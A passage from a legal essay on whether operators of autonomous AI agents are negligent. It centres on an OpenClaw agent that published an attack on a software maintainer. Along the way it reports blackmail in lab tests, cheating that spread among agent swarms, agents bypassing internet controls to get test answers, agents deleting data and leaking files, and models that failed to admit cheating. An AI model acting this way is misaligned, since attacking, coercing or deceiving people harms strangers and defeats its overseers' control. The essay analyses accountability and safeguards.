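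*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, covers conduct closer to social harm. The project gathered 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts and used a language model to sort them. Seventy-three concerned unauthorised communication. The project rated 3.4% of all the incidents as severe and about four-fifths as negligible or minor. Nobody verified the complaints, and nobody knows how many tasks went well, so the collection shows that users were complaining about this kind of conduct but not how common it was.

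An agent can also pick up bad behavior from other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent cheat. After seeing a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% cheated. The experiments tested cheating on tasks, so they don't show that a quarrelsome agent makes others quarrelsome. But the Rathbun operator suspected that the agent's combative lines appeared after it had spent time on Moltbook. An operator who sends an agent there in December 2026 has better reason to expect that it may pick up behavior from other agents.

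### Do tests that tempt a model count?

An operator would object that researchers who try to make a system misbehave usually succeed, so these tests are weak evidence of what happens when someone uses it for an ordinary job. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar point when Stokel-Walker interviewed her about the AISI incident: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Several of the researchers partly agree. Anthropic acknowledged that its scenarios forced models to choose between failure and harm, and that placing the compromising emails so prominently may have encouraged models to use them. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and did not try to estimate how often agents fail.

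The objection is a good one against treating a laboratory rate as a forecast. A jury that heard "96%" without the test conditions would be badly misled, and a judge might well exclude the figure or insist that the conditions be explained. The objection is weaker against using the tests to show that an operator had notice of the risk. A claimant has to show that a reasonable person would have recognised a risk of this general kind, and a small risk can be enough, as it was for the shipowners in the second *Wagon Mound* case. The likelihood of harm still matters, mainly in deciding how much care the operator should have taken.

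The objection also does not apply to part of the later evidence. METR excluded tests designed to provoke misconduct, AISI did not prompt its models to cheat, and the incidents involving Boyd and Yue happened while they were using the software for themselves.

Artificial tests may understate the problem. In a version of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so the tests could either understate or overstate the problem.

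The control runs may be the most useful evidence for a court. They suggest that trouble is more likely when something blocks an agent's goal, and that models do not blackmail people at random. That helps an operator whose agent sorts photographs, but not one whose agent submits code to volunteer maintainers, who reject contributions every day.

### What courts expect different operators to know

A hobbyist must know what an ordinary careful person doing the same thing would know. In *Delair v. McAdoo* (1936), a driver's worn tyre burst and his car hit another. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reasoned that any ordinary person knows a tyre worn through to the fabric is dangerous, so not knowing did not excuse the driver. Nobody would expect a hobbyist to read research papers or system cards, but a court could reasonably expect them to read the security page of software that will write to strangers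 while they are away, and to notice a warning that had been on the news.

By 21 February 2026, the warnings on that page were plainer. They described OpenClaw as "both a product and an experiment" with no "perfectly secure" setup, and advised users to start with the least access that works. The UN University Campus Computing Centre reports that one of OpenClaw's maintainers had written on the project's chat server that it was "far too dangerous" for anyone who couldn't use a command line. A beginner who used it anyway would have trouble pleading inexperience, because courts generally hold beginners to the standard of a reasonably careful person.

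The hobbyist's best answer is that the software's defaults might have suggested to a user that approval was unnecessary. According to a later version of the documentation, OpenClaw intentionally lets an agent run commands on the operator's machine without asking for approval. This argument is reasonable for commands on the operator's own computer but weaker for publishing essays about other people.

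Under § 12 of the Restatement (Third) on physical and emotional harm, a court takes into account knowledge and skill that exceed most people's, so a professional developer has to use what they know. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026), which a machine-learning researcher published eight days after the Rathbun post, shows what such a developer might know about agents. The researcher installed OpenClaw on a separate machine rather than a work laptop. The article reports that the agent updates its own instruction files, and that it "takes initiative" when running on Claude, while OpenAI's Codex kept asking for permission. Someone with that experience knows that switching models changes how the agent behaves. The Rathbun operator, who switched between several companies' models, may have known it too.

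Experts are surprised too, as Yue's deleted inbox shows. An operator could argue that if a director at a leading laboratory did not foresee such behavior, nobody could expect a hobbyist to. The argument is good for the first few incidents but weakens with each one that reaches the news.

Among operators, companies face the most demanding standard, partly because the law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in their jobs. If its security team has read about agents that leak data, the company cannot claim ignorance when its marketing department deploys one. A company that sells an agent has to know more. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held an asbestos manufacturer to an expert's knowledge of its product, including a duty to keep up with the science. That duty would cover system cards and AISI's reports.

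Governments have started to make similar distinctions. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw*, guidance from Singapore's digital regulator dated 14 May 2026, warns of unintended actions that result from an agent's "creative problem-solving". It sets different expectations for personal experiments, internal company use and public-facing use. It also says that people should accept the risks deliberately, not by overlooking a default setting. The guidance would not bind an American court, but a company would struggle to justify never having consulted it.

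Actual knowledge can override all of these categories. Once an operator learns that their own agent has spammed or insulted someone, what hobbyists in general know no longer matters. The Rathbun operator had such knowledge once the agent reported that people were reacting badly. That report came too late to prevent the post, but it bears on everything the agent did afterwards.

### January and December

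The same unrequested act can be surprising in one month and familiar a few months later:

| What the agent does unasked | Public warning by 11 February 2026 | Added by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages strangers | OpenClaw's documentation and Boyd's 500 messages | 73 complaints of unauthorised communication |
| Attacks or pressures a named person | Simulated blackmail in Anthropic's tests | The Rathbun post, and the agent that pressured a maintainer during AISI's tests |
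| Reveals private information | OpenClaw's account of an agent sharing its owner's files | Disclosures by the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested |
| Deletes things its owner or others need | Little directly on point | Yue's inbox and the shared file in Gray Swan's tests |

The second row has changed most, in large part because of the Rathbun post. Shambaugh could find no precedent for the post, which helps the agent's operator argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable. The post is now so well known that this defence is much harder for anyone whose agent does something similar.

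The change also affects the careful operator whose agent has permission only to submit code but one night opens a blog account and publishes an attack. In January 2026, that operator could fairly have said that nobody had reported such behavior outside a laboratory. By December, METR's catalogue and the AISI incident showed agents going beyond their instructions, in one case by creating false identities online. A jury could find that the operator should have known this might happen. The operator would then have to argue that restricting the agent's permissions and checking its work every evening were enough.

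## What does reasonable care in running an agent require?

An operator who restricted an agent's permissions and checked its work every evening will argue that this was reasonable care. Whether it was is a question of breach, and judges seldom tell jurors much more than to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. Lawyers who want a more exact test usually turn to *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a 1947 opinion about a sunken barge.

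### The Hand formula

One afternoon in January 1944, six barges broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor after men from a tug had adjusted their ropes. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant, or bargee, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

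In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, the companies responsible for the tug were at fault, but the court also had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless. Learned Hand (1947) wrote that the care an owner owes depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is careless if B is less than P multiplied by L.

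Hand held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, in a harbour crowded with hurried wartime traffic. He wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

The bargee could not have prevented the breakaway, because the men adjusting the ropes would have ignored him, but he could have found the hole and called the tugs. An operator watching an agent has two chances to help, first by stopping a harmful act and then by limiting the damage.

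Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) on physical and emotional harm lists the same factors without the formula. Courts generally consider one omitted precaution at a time, so the useful comparison is between the burden of that precaution and the expected loss it would have avoided.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent publishes 100 posts a month and its operator needs two minutes to review each one. At $50 an hour, reviewing every post costs about $167 a month. Suppose also that a harmful post does $20,000 of damage and that five of the 100 posts name a real person. Reviewing only those five costs about $8 a month.

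| Share of posts that are harmful | Expected loss per month | Is it careless not to review all 100? | Is it careless not to review the five? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 12,000 | $167 | Break-even | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | $20 | No | Yes |

The last column assumes that every harmful post names someone. That is roughly true of defamation, but not of leaked passwords or dangerous advice.

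Reviewers also miss some harmful posts. If the operator catches four in five, reading every post breaks even when about 1 in 9,600 is harmful, rather than 1 in 12,000. Even if only 1 in 100,000 is harmful, reading the five posts would avoid $16 of expected loss a month, about twice what it costs.

Nobody knows the value of P. The published misbehaviour rates mostly measure cheating on tasks, not attacks on people, so a jury would have to make a rough estimate. That may be enough when the precaution takes so little effort. If review caught every harmful post, reading the five posts would be worthwhile unless P were below about 1 in 240,000.

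The formula counts a dollar of a stranger's loss the same as a dollar of the operator's own time. A hobbyist therefore can't justify skipping an $8 check on the ground that someone else would suffer the $20,000 loss.

Careful operators will still cause some harm. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. In the example, an operator who reads the five riskiest of 100 posts is probably not careless if one of the others hurts somebody, in which case the victim gets no compensation. Negligence law treats careful drivers the same way. The objection is serious only if much of the harm from agents would happen despite reasonable care.

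### Instructions

The easiest precaution is to tell the agent what not to do. By July 2026, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the default persona file, included the line "When in doubt, ask before acting externally" and an instruction to be careful with "anything public". Its default workspace rules also tell an agent to ask before sending emails, tweets or public posts.

MJ Rathbun's persona file repeats much of the template's closing section almost word for word, but it has no "Boundaries" section and no instruction to ask before acting in public. If the template already contained both in early February, either the operator or the agent removed them, and Shambaugh's lawyer would want to know which of the two did it.

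By November, OpenClaw had changed the wording to "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for". That wording would have covered the Davos sponsorship. It fits the Rathbun post less well, because the operator had told the agent to blog often and respond to comments, so the agent could have treated the post as one it had been asked to write.

Adding an instruction to a file takes a minute, but the agent may not follow it. IMDA's guidance on OpenClaw warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" such instructions, and recommends using system controls to enforce approval where possible. Anthropic's blackmail tests support that advice, since an explicit prohibition reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

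The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open-source projects, is more confident in instructions. Its *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files*, a draft still under review, proposes rules for agents that begin "Do not publish". According to the draft, telling a human to review does not stop an agent from posting, but telling the agent not to post does. Such an instruction probably works most of the time. An operator who relies only on instructions has taken a real precaution, but would have trouble explaining why they left the agent able to disobey.

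### Permissions

Operators can prevent an agent from misusing a tool by not giving it that tool. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. IMDA suggests running several agents with narrow roles instead of one that can do everything. It also advises operators to test an agent's limits by asking it to do something forbidden, and to keep the off switch and logs where the agent cannot change them.

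These controls are more reliable than instructions, but they make the agent less useful. IMDA accepts that a personal assistant needs broad access to be helpful. The controls can also be hard to apply precisely. According to Shambaugh, MJ Rathbun submitted code, commented and blogged through the same GitHub command-line tool, so the operator could not have removed the tool without ending the project.

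The operator could have reduced the harm by not telling the agent to create a website. The agent might still have attacked Shambaugh in the discussion of its code, but matplotlib's maintainers could have hidden the comment there.

### Approval

An operator can let an agent keep its tools and have a person approve its riskiest actions. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval for actions that may trigger liability, irreversible actions such as making payments or sending communications, and behaviour unusual for the agent. It advises blocking an action by default when the approver can't be reached.

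This makes an agent easier to supervise at night than a barge. The post can wait as a draft until the operator wakes up. The delay does almost no harm to a hobby blog, but it matters more for an agent that answers customers or negotiates with people in other time zones.

The main weakness of approval is that people stop reading what they approve. If 1 post in 1,000 is harmful and an agent publishes 100 a month, its operator will on average approve about 999 harmless posts over ten months before a harmful one appears. By then, the operator may be approving posts out of habit. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes automation bias as the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably in the past.

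Asking for approval less often should help. If all the harmful posts are among the five a month that name a person, the operator reads about 50 posts in those ten months, and one of them is harmful. The Chinese technology company Tencent applies a similar idea in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. IMDA reports that CodeBuddy can read files without approval but must ask before editing them or making network requests, and that users can loosen these settings for low-risk projects. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language before asking for approval.

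IMDA suggests that organisations track how often reviewers reject an action and how quickly they respond, because a low rejection rate or very fast replies may indicate rubber-stamping. A hobbyist is unlikely to audit their own approvals this way, but a claimant who obtained the records could. An operator who approved 1,100 words in three seconds would struggle to persuade a jury that they had read them.

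### Monitoring and logs

Monitoring can catch harm that approval misses, but usually only after it has begun. MJ Rathbun published its attack eight hours into a 59-hour run, so an evening check might have found the post within a day but would not have prevented it. IMDA advises against leaving an agent unsupervised for long periods, especially when it can run commands or use accounts.

The check has to cover the agent's actual output. Asking the agent what it did is not enough, since AISI found that models do not reliably admit to cheating. An automatic alert for any post containing a person's name would cost little, and a second model could check the post for signs of hostility. Either method would miss some posts, but a person would have much less to read.

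Logs help an operator see what went wrong and help a court decide who was responsible. IMDA notes that OpenClaw by default stores its logs in a temporary directory that is cleared when the computer restarts, and advises operators to move them somewhere permanent. This is a one-time change that takes little effort. Missing logs are rarely a breach in themselves because their absence does not directly cause the injury.

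Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, suggests that companies document their risk controls because jurors may see an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. That is good advice only for a company that follows its controls, because the records can hurt one that doesn't. The Apache Software Foundation warns projects that if their rules require a named person to approve every publication while a bot merges its own changes, the rules merely document the gap between policy and practice.

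### Custom and official guidance

Official guidance about agents does not bind American courts in a negligence case, but either side may use it as evidence of what was reasonable. Much of it came too late to count against the Rathbun operator, including the Australian-led guidance and Singapore's guidance on OpenClaw, both from May 2026. Singapore published the first version of its general framework on 19 January, about three weeks before the attack, but wrote it for organisations, and few American hobbyists would have known about it.

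An operator in December 2026 has less excuse. In August, Australian news reports described an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded with advice for individuals and families as well as businesses. It recommended that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, especially when the agent might interact with other users.

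Much of the guidance is about security, so it protects the operator more than strangers. The Rathbun operator already had the isolated machine and dedicated accounts that IMDA recommends, but these measures don't rebut a claim that nobody read the posts.

Common practice is also evidence of reasonable care, but courts can find a common practice careless. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), the court held tug owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though few other tug lines supplied radios. So an operator can't win merely by showing that most OpenClaw users let their agents post freely.

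Shambaugh could point to a different custom. Matplotlib, the project the operator sent the agent to, required a human to vouch for any new code, and an unsupervised agent plainly broke that rule. The operator would reply that matplotlib made the rule to prevent bad code, not personal attacks. A jury could reasonably see the rule as a sign that maintainers expected a responsible person to be involved, but it would not settle whether the operator was careless about the blog.

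### Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao proposes a more specific test, which asks whether the developer designed the system to keep the agent within the plan it shares with its user. The test has four requirements:

1. **Constraint verification gates.** Before an action that is irreversible, costly, legally significant or likely to affect third parties, the agent must describe what it plans to do and get the user's confirmation.
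2. **Epistemic transparency.** When someone may rely on the agent's recommendation for an important decision, the agent must show its sources and how uncertain it is.
3. **Runtime grounding.** During long tasks, the system must check periodically that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. It might renew permissions, limit the number of actions or verify sources before the agent makes factual claims.
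4. **Forensic logging.** Whoever controls the records must keep a tamper-evident history of prompts, actions and approvals. If the records are missing, a court could shift the burden of proof to that party.

Yao argues that courts could apply this test without judging a model's outputs, because an expert can examine the code to see whether the features exist. Some of these features already exist in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which ask for approval before certain technical actions, such as running commands. Yao objects that such tools do not necessarily ask before publishing a damaging claim about someone or making a large financial commitment.

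The test is harder to apply to free software that anyone can modify, such as OpenClaw, because users can delete a confirmation step that a company could keep in a product it controls. Yao partly addresses this by treating a user's informed choice of an autonomous mode as evidence that could increase the user's share of the fault. But on this view, a setting such as "send replies autonomously" would not excuse a developer whose agent then invented and published accusations, unless the system had given specific warnings or asked again.

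The operator's message "you respond, dont ask me" closely resembles that setting. The operator sent it informally instead of choosing it on a screen that explained the risks, so the developer could not easily claim that the operator had accepted them. The message would still count against the operator, because Shambaugh never agreed to those risks.

Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the standard on users, who may get used to confirmation requests or find ways around them, which is a reason to require few of them. For operators using the standard as a checklist, the first and third requirements matter most for preventing harm to strangers. An agent that had to verify its sources before making claims about a person might not have published the invented details about Shambaugh, although it could still have published an accurate but hostile post.

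### After the harm

Once an agent has hurt someone, the operator knows far more about the risk, and many useful precautions take only minutes. The operator can stop the agent, save the logs, and correct or remove what it published. IMDA advises restoring an agent that has behaved abnormally to a known good state. If the agent edits its own persona file, that means checking the file too. The operator should save the logs before rebuilding the machine, because rebuilding may erase them.

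Removing a post can also destroy evidence. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record. A prominent correction at the top of the post would have preserved the record and warned readers. The federal rules of evidence and similar rules in most states generally bar a claimant from using later safety improvements, such as an added review step, to prove negligence.

Under section 39 of the Restatement (Third), someone whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or minimise that harm, even if the conduct was blameless. The risk must be characteristic of the conduct. A driver who blamelessly knocks a pole into the road, for example, must move it or warn other drivers. The section might apply if an agent published a stranger's home address and angry readers threatened to go there, provided the court accepted that this danger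 is characteristic of running such an agent.

Section 39 does not cover a continuing risk to reputation, so it would not help Shambaugh much. But he would not need it for anything the agent did after the attack, because an operator who keeps an agent running is still engaged in the risky activity. A court can judge the decision to keep it running by the ordinary standard of care, within the usual limits on duty and harm. Section 39 is mainly useful when the operator's only failure is leaving something dangerous in place.

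### The Rathbun operator

The strongest argument that the operator was negligent is that they told the agent not to ask for approval. The agent was already reporting comments on its work, so the operator could have added a checkpoint without installing anything, by asking to see a draft before the agent replied to a critic or wrote about a named person.

Reading the 1,100-word attack would have taken about five minutes, or roughly $4 at $50 an hour. If a false attack does $20,000 of damage, reading is worthwhile when the chance of one is above about 1 in 4,800. Shambaugh's actual losses may be much smaller. If they were $2,000, the threshold would be about 1 in 480. A jury could still think the risk was higher than that for an agent whose persona file said "Don't stand down" and that was replying to someone who had just rejected its work.

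The operator would dispute the probability of the loss, since nobody had reported an attack like this in ordinary use, and its size, since Shambaugh himself called the attack "ineffectual". The operator could add that the project was an experiment in autonomy, so reading every message would have defeated its purpose.

The last point is weak because only the posts about people needed review, not the code. The small loss is a better argument, but the formula covers all foreseeable harm, not just the harm that occurred. Unreviewed posts could also have exposed private information or accused someone of a crime, and reading them would have reduced those risks.

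An operator who paid so little attention might have approved the attack without reading it properly. That wouldn't be a defence, because the claim is that a careful operator would have read the draft and stopped it.

The other allegations vary in strength. The persona file allegation depends on who wrote the combative lines, which is unclear. Giving the agent a blog was reasonable if someone was going to read the posts before they went up. The operator's response to the attack looks worse, because the operator kept the agent running after learning of the post. The agent apologized, but the original post stayed up.

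The bargee's absence in *Carroll Towing* mattered because nearby tugs could have saved the barge if he had been aboard to call them. A quick correction might have helped Shambaugh less, because he soon published a widely read reply.

If a judge accepted that the operator owed Shambaugh a duty, the judge would probably let a jury decide breach, and the jury would have good reason to find it in the instruction not to ask. The operator who allowed only code submissions, wrote a polite persona file and checked every evening is in a much better position. Blocking the agent from opening accounts on other websites would have been safer, and IMDA recommends routing an agent's internet traffic through a filter that can do this. A company should probably have such a filter by now. For a hobbyist who had already withheld permission to publish, the filter might not have been worth the trouble in early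 2026, and a jury could fairly decide that the evening checks were enough.

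## Does the agent's own decision excuse the operator?

Even if a jury finds the operator careless, the operator can argue that the agent caused the harm by itself. Nobody told MJ Rathbun to attack Shambaugh. The operator would say that the agent chose to write the post, and that this choice came between the operator's carelessness and the damage. When a human makes the later choice, the law sometimes excuses the person who was careless earlier.

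### Superseding cause

A superseding cause is a later act that ends the first party's liability. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), a railway's tank car derailed and spilled gasoline into a street, and a man struck a match that set off an explosion. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if he had only been lighting a cigar, but not if he had meant to start a fire, because a railway did not have to expect a crime. An operator would want the agent treated like someone who meant to start a fire. The agent researched a man's past and wrote 1,100 words against him, which looks much more deliberate than starting a fire by accident.

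Modern courts put less weight on whether the later act was deliberate. Section 34 of the Restatement (Third) on physical and emotional harm applies the risk standard even when an independent act or a force of nature also contributed, so a careless person stays liable for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. A landlord who leaves the street door of a block of flats unlocked is careless mainly because an intruder might walk in, so the intruder's crime does not excuse the landlord.

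New York's highest court reasoned similarly in *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980). A contractor had not properly protected a street excavation. A driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, drove into the site and hit a worker, who was splashed with boiling enamel and caught fire. The driver was plainly at fault, but the contractor remained liable because a car entering the site was the danger that a proper barrier should have guarded against.

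The same reasoning works against the Rathbun operator. Leaving an agent's posts unread is careless because the agent may publish something harmful, and someone should have been reading them because the agent acts independently. A court would not need to decide whether software can "act", since § 34 covers both independent acts and natural forces.

The defence works better when a third person intervenes. Suppose a thief steals the operator's computer, rewrites the persona file and sends the agent after a personal enemy. The risk of theft is not why operators should review posts, so a court could well excuse the operator. The case is harder when a stranger takes over an agent by hiding instructions in a web page, because OpenClaw's security page warned about strangers who trick agents.

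Superseding cause adds very little to the defense of a careful operator whose agent opened a blog account without permission. If reasonable care required a filter to stop the agent from opening accounts, the agent's decision to open one does not excuse the operator, because that was the risk the filter was meant to prevent. If reasonable care did not require the filter, the operator was not careless and does not need the defense.

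### What California's statute leaves open

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, often called AB 316 after the bill that created it, took effect on 1 January 2026, six weeks before the attack on Shambaugh. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Every operator uses an agent, and one who writes its persona file has arguably modified it as well.

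Legislators were acting in advance. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), reports no example of a defendant who had won with this defence. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, fearing that courts would read it to exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The committee answered that claimants would still have to prove every element of their case and that defendants could still rebut them. The version the committee analysed did not say this explicitly, but the enacted section does, and it preserves the three kinds of evidence that the opponents had listed.

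An operator in California therefore can't argue that it isn't liable because the agent made the decision. The operator can still call an expert to testify that no coding agent had ever attacked anyone, because that evidence concerns foreseeability. No settled case law interprets the section yet, so the answers below rely on its wording.

| What the operator argues | Is it open under § 1714.46? |
|---|---|
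| The agent chose to write the post, so the operator is not responsible | No |
| Nobody could have foreseen that a coding agent would attack a person | Yes, as evidence on foreseeability |
| The agent would have made the same accusations in the code discussion, so giving it a blog made no difference | Yes, as evidence on causation |
| The model's developer should have trained it not to do this | Yes, as evidence of another's fault |
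| A hacker had taken over the agent | Yes, as a defence based on a third person's act |
| Operators owe strangers no duty to protect their reputations | Yes, because the section does not create a duty |

The section untidily gives causation and foreseeability as examples of an "affirmative defense", which the defendant has to prove, although the claimant normally has to prove both. A claimant could argue that this wording shifts the burden of proof, but the committee's analysis strongly suggests that it doesn't. The term does fit superseding cause, which California's standard jury instructions treat as an affirmative defence when a third person intervened.

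The section also lets a defendant point to the fault of "any other person or entity". An operator might call the agent an entity and ask the jury to assign it, say, 60% of the fault. A judge should refuse, because that would largely restore the barred defence, and the agent could never pay its share.

The statute probably changes few results in negligence cases, because § 34 already defeats most versions of the argument the statute forbids. But it spares claimants the cost of litigating the point, and it prevents a lawyer from telling a California jury that the machine is to blame instead of the defendant.

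### Defendants who blamed the software

Air Canada raised a defence close to the barred one. In 2022 its website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its actual policy required passengers to apply before the flight. When Moffatt brought a claim, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and that he should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

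British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected both arguments in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that an airline is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada had to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

*Moffatt* is good evidence of how a judge might receive the "separate entity" argument, but the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts. Its facts also made liability easier to find. Air Canada put the chatbot on its own site for customers to rely on, and the chatbot did its assigned job badly. MJ Rathbun did something its operator had not assigned, to a man who was not a customer. Reingold, Danaher and Burns (2026), in *When AI Speaks for Itself*, still think a Canadian court could extend the reasoning to an agent's defamatory post.

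American litigation over AI agents' unrequested acts began in earnest after a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that about 700 OpenAI agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI acknowledged that experimental models in a cybersecurity evaluation had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face concluded that the models were trying to obtain the test answers.

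The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the claim rests on California's computer crime statute and cites § 1714.46 to block the defence that the agents did the hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Even if LASST is right about that defence, it would still have to prove what OpenAI knew, because the complaint alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused someone to access them. LASST seems to recognise this. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, it alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards.

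California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. These claims avoid the limits on duty that a private negligence claimant would face. The state wants court orders and penalties of $2,500 per violation. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control and had publicly disclosed 27. Bonta called the attack a "predictable result" of the company's culture (Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

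That reply could hurt OpenAI in a negligence case, because a widely recognized problem is foreseeable. The 80 incidents would hurt it more. Both suits are at an early stage, and neither resembles a claim against a hobbyist. OpenAI trained the models, built the test and ran the agents, so it was both developer and operator and has few others to blame.

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, an agent entered its users' own password-protected Amazon accounts at their request. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports a preliminary ruling that users' consent might not be enough once Amazon had withdrawn its permission. In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated the agent as a tool rather than a person. It sent the case back and left open whether users might be liable themselves, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), a business site.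 The court compared the agent to a web browser, and Forkast argues that the comparison leaves a gap in liability. The gap is real when nobody asked for the act, because a browser goes where its user clicks, whereas the Rathbun agent picked its own target.

### Why software is not a legal agent

The name "agent" suggests a comparison with the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the definition in § 1.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, under which agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents.

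Software can't consent, and a comment on § 1.04 of the same Restatement expressly rules it out as a legal agent. A computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it. If it malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other instrument. The American Law Institute published that comment in 2006, long before today's AI agents, but the rule that a legal agent must be a person has not changed. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes denying personhood to AI.

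Under the rule, a claimant can't hold an operator vicariously liable as an employer or principal in the ordinary way, and an operator can't claim the protections that employers have when an employee acts outside the job. Courts still reason by analogy, and each side has an analogy it prefers.

An employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of employment, however carefully it chose and supervised them. A small deviation, or detour, stays within that scope, but a "frolic", a term from the English case *Joel v. Morison* (1834), does not. Under § 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an employee's act falls outside the scope when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

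The agent's attack resembles a salesman slandering a rival to win an order more than a driver taking the van to visit a friend, which the law calls a frolic. The operator had told the agent to submit code, keep a blog and answer comments, and the attack was a reply to a comment on that blog about that code. Calling the attack a frolic also invites a comparison with employers, who are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work even if the employers were not careless. A frolic rules out only this vicarious liability. An employer can still be liable for its own careless supervision, a rule that *Moore Charitable Foundation* applied to an investment bank.

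Someone who hires an independent contractor, such as a builder, is usually not liable for the contractor's torts, because the contractor decides how to do the work. Operators similarly set goals and leave the method to the agent. But the legal test is mainly whether the hirer has the right to control the work, even if they never use it. A homeowner can't dictate a plumber's every movement, but the Rathbun operator could have changed any instruction at any time, and no contract with the agent limited those changes. Even a hirer of an independent contractor is liable for carelessly choosing an incompetent one. The analogy fails most clearly after the harm, because the victim can sue a builder but not an agent.

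Mukherjee and Chang use the example of a dog, which nobody sues, to show that a claim over something that acts without being a person is brought against its owner or keeper. Under § 23 of the Restatement (Third), the owner of an animal with dangerous tendencies abnormal for its kind is strictly liable if the owner knew or had reason to know of them. Otherwise the claimant generally has to prove negligence. By this analogy, the agent's own choice does not excuse its operator, and the operator's knowledge of that particular agent matters. An operator who kept the agent running after the attack resembles the owner of a dog that has already bitten someone.

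The analogy to animals with abnormally dangerous tendencies is less convincing as a basis for strict liability. That rule covers only physical harm, and if most agents sometimes break rules, an agent that does so is not abnormal for its kind.

For negligence purposes, the closest analogy to an operator and its agent is a parent and child, because children make their own decisions and a parent's liability still depends on what the parent did. At common law, parents are not liable merely because their child hurt someone. They are liable for their own carelessness if they could control the child and knew, or should have known, that control was necessary. The analogy understates operators' responsibility in one respect. Society tolerates some risk from children because it needs people to raise them, whereas running an agent overnight is optional.

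Someone who lends a car to a known drunk can be liable for the crash, even though the drunk was driving. Lawyers call this negligent entrustment. By analogy, the operator lends the agent a GitHub account, a blog or a payment card. The analogy puts the focus on those permissions, which the operator chose and can explain, but it doesn't prove that the operator had reason to distrust the agent. An operator who had read about Boyd's 500 messages had some reason, and one whose agent had already misbehaved had strong reason.

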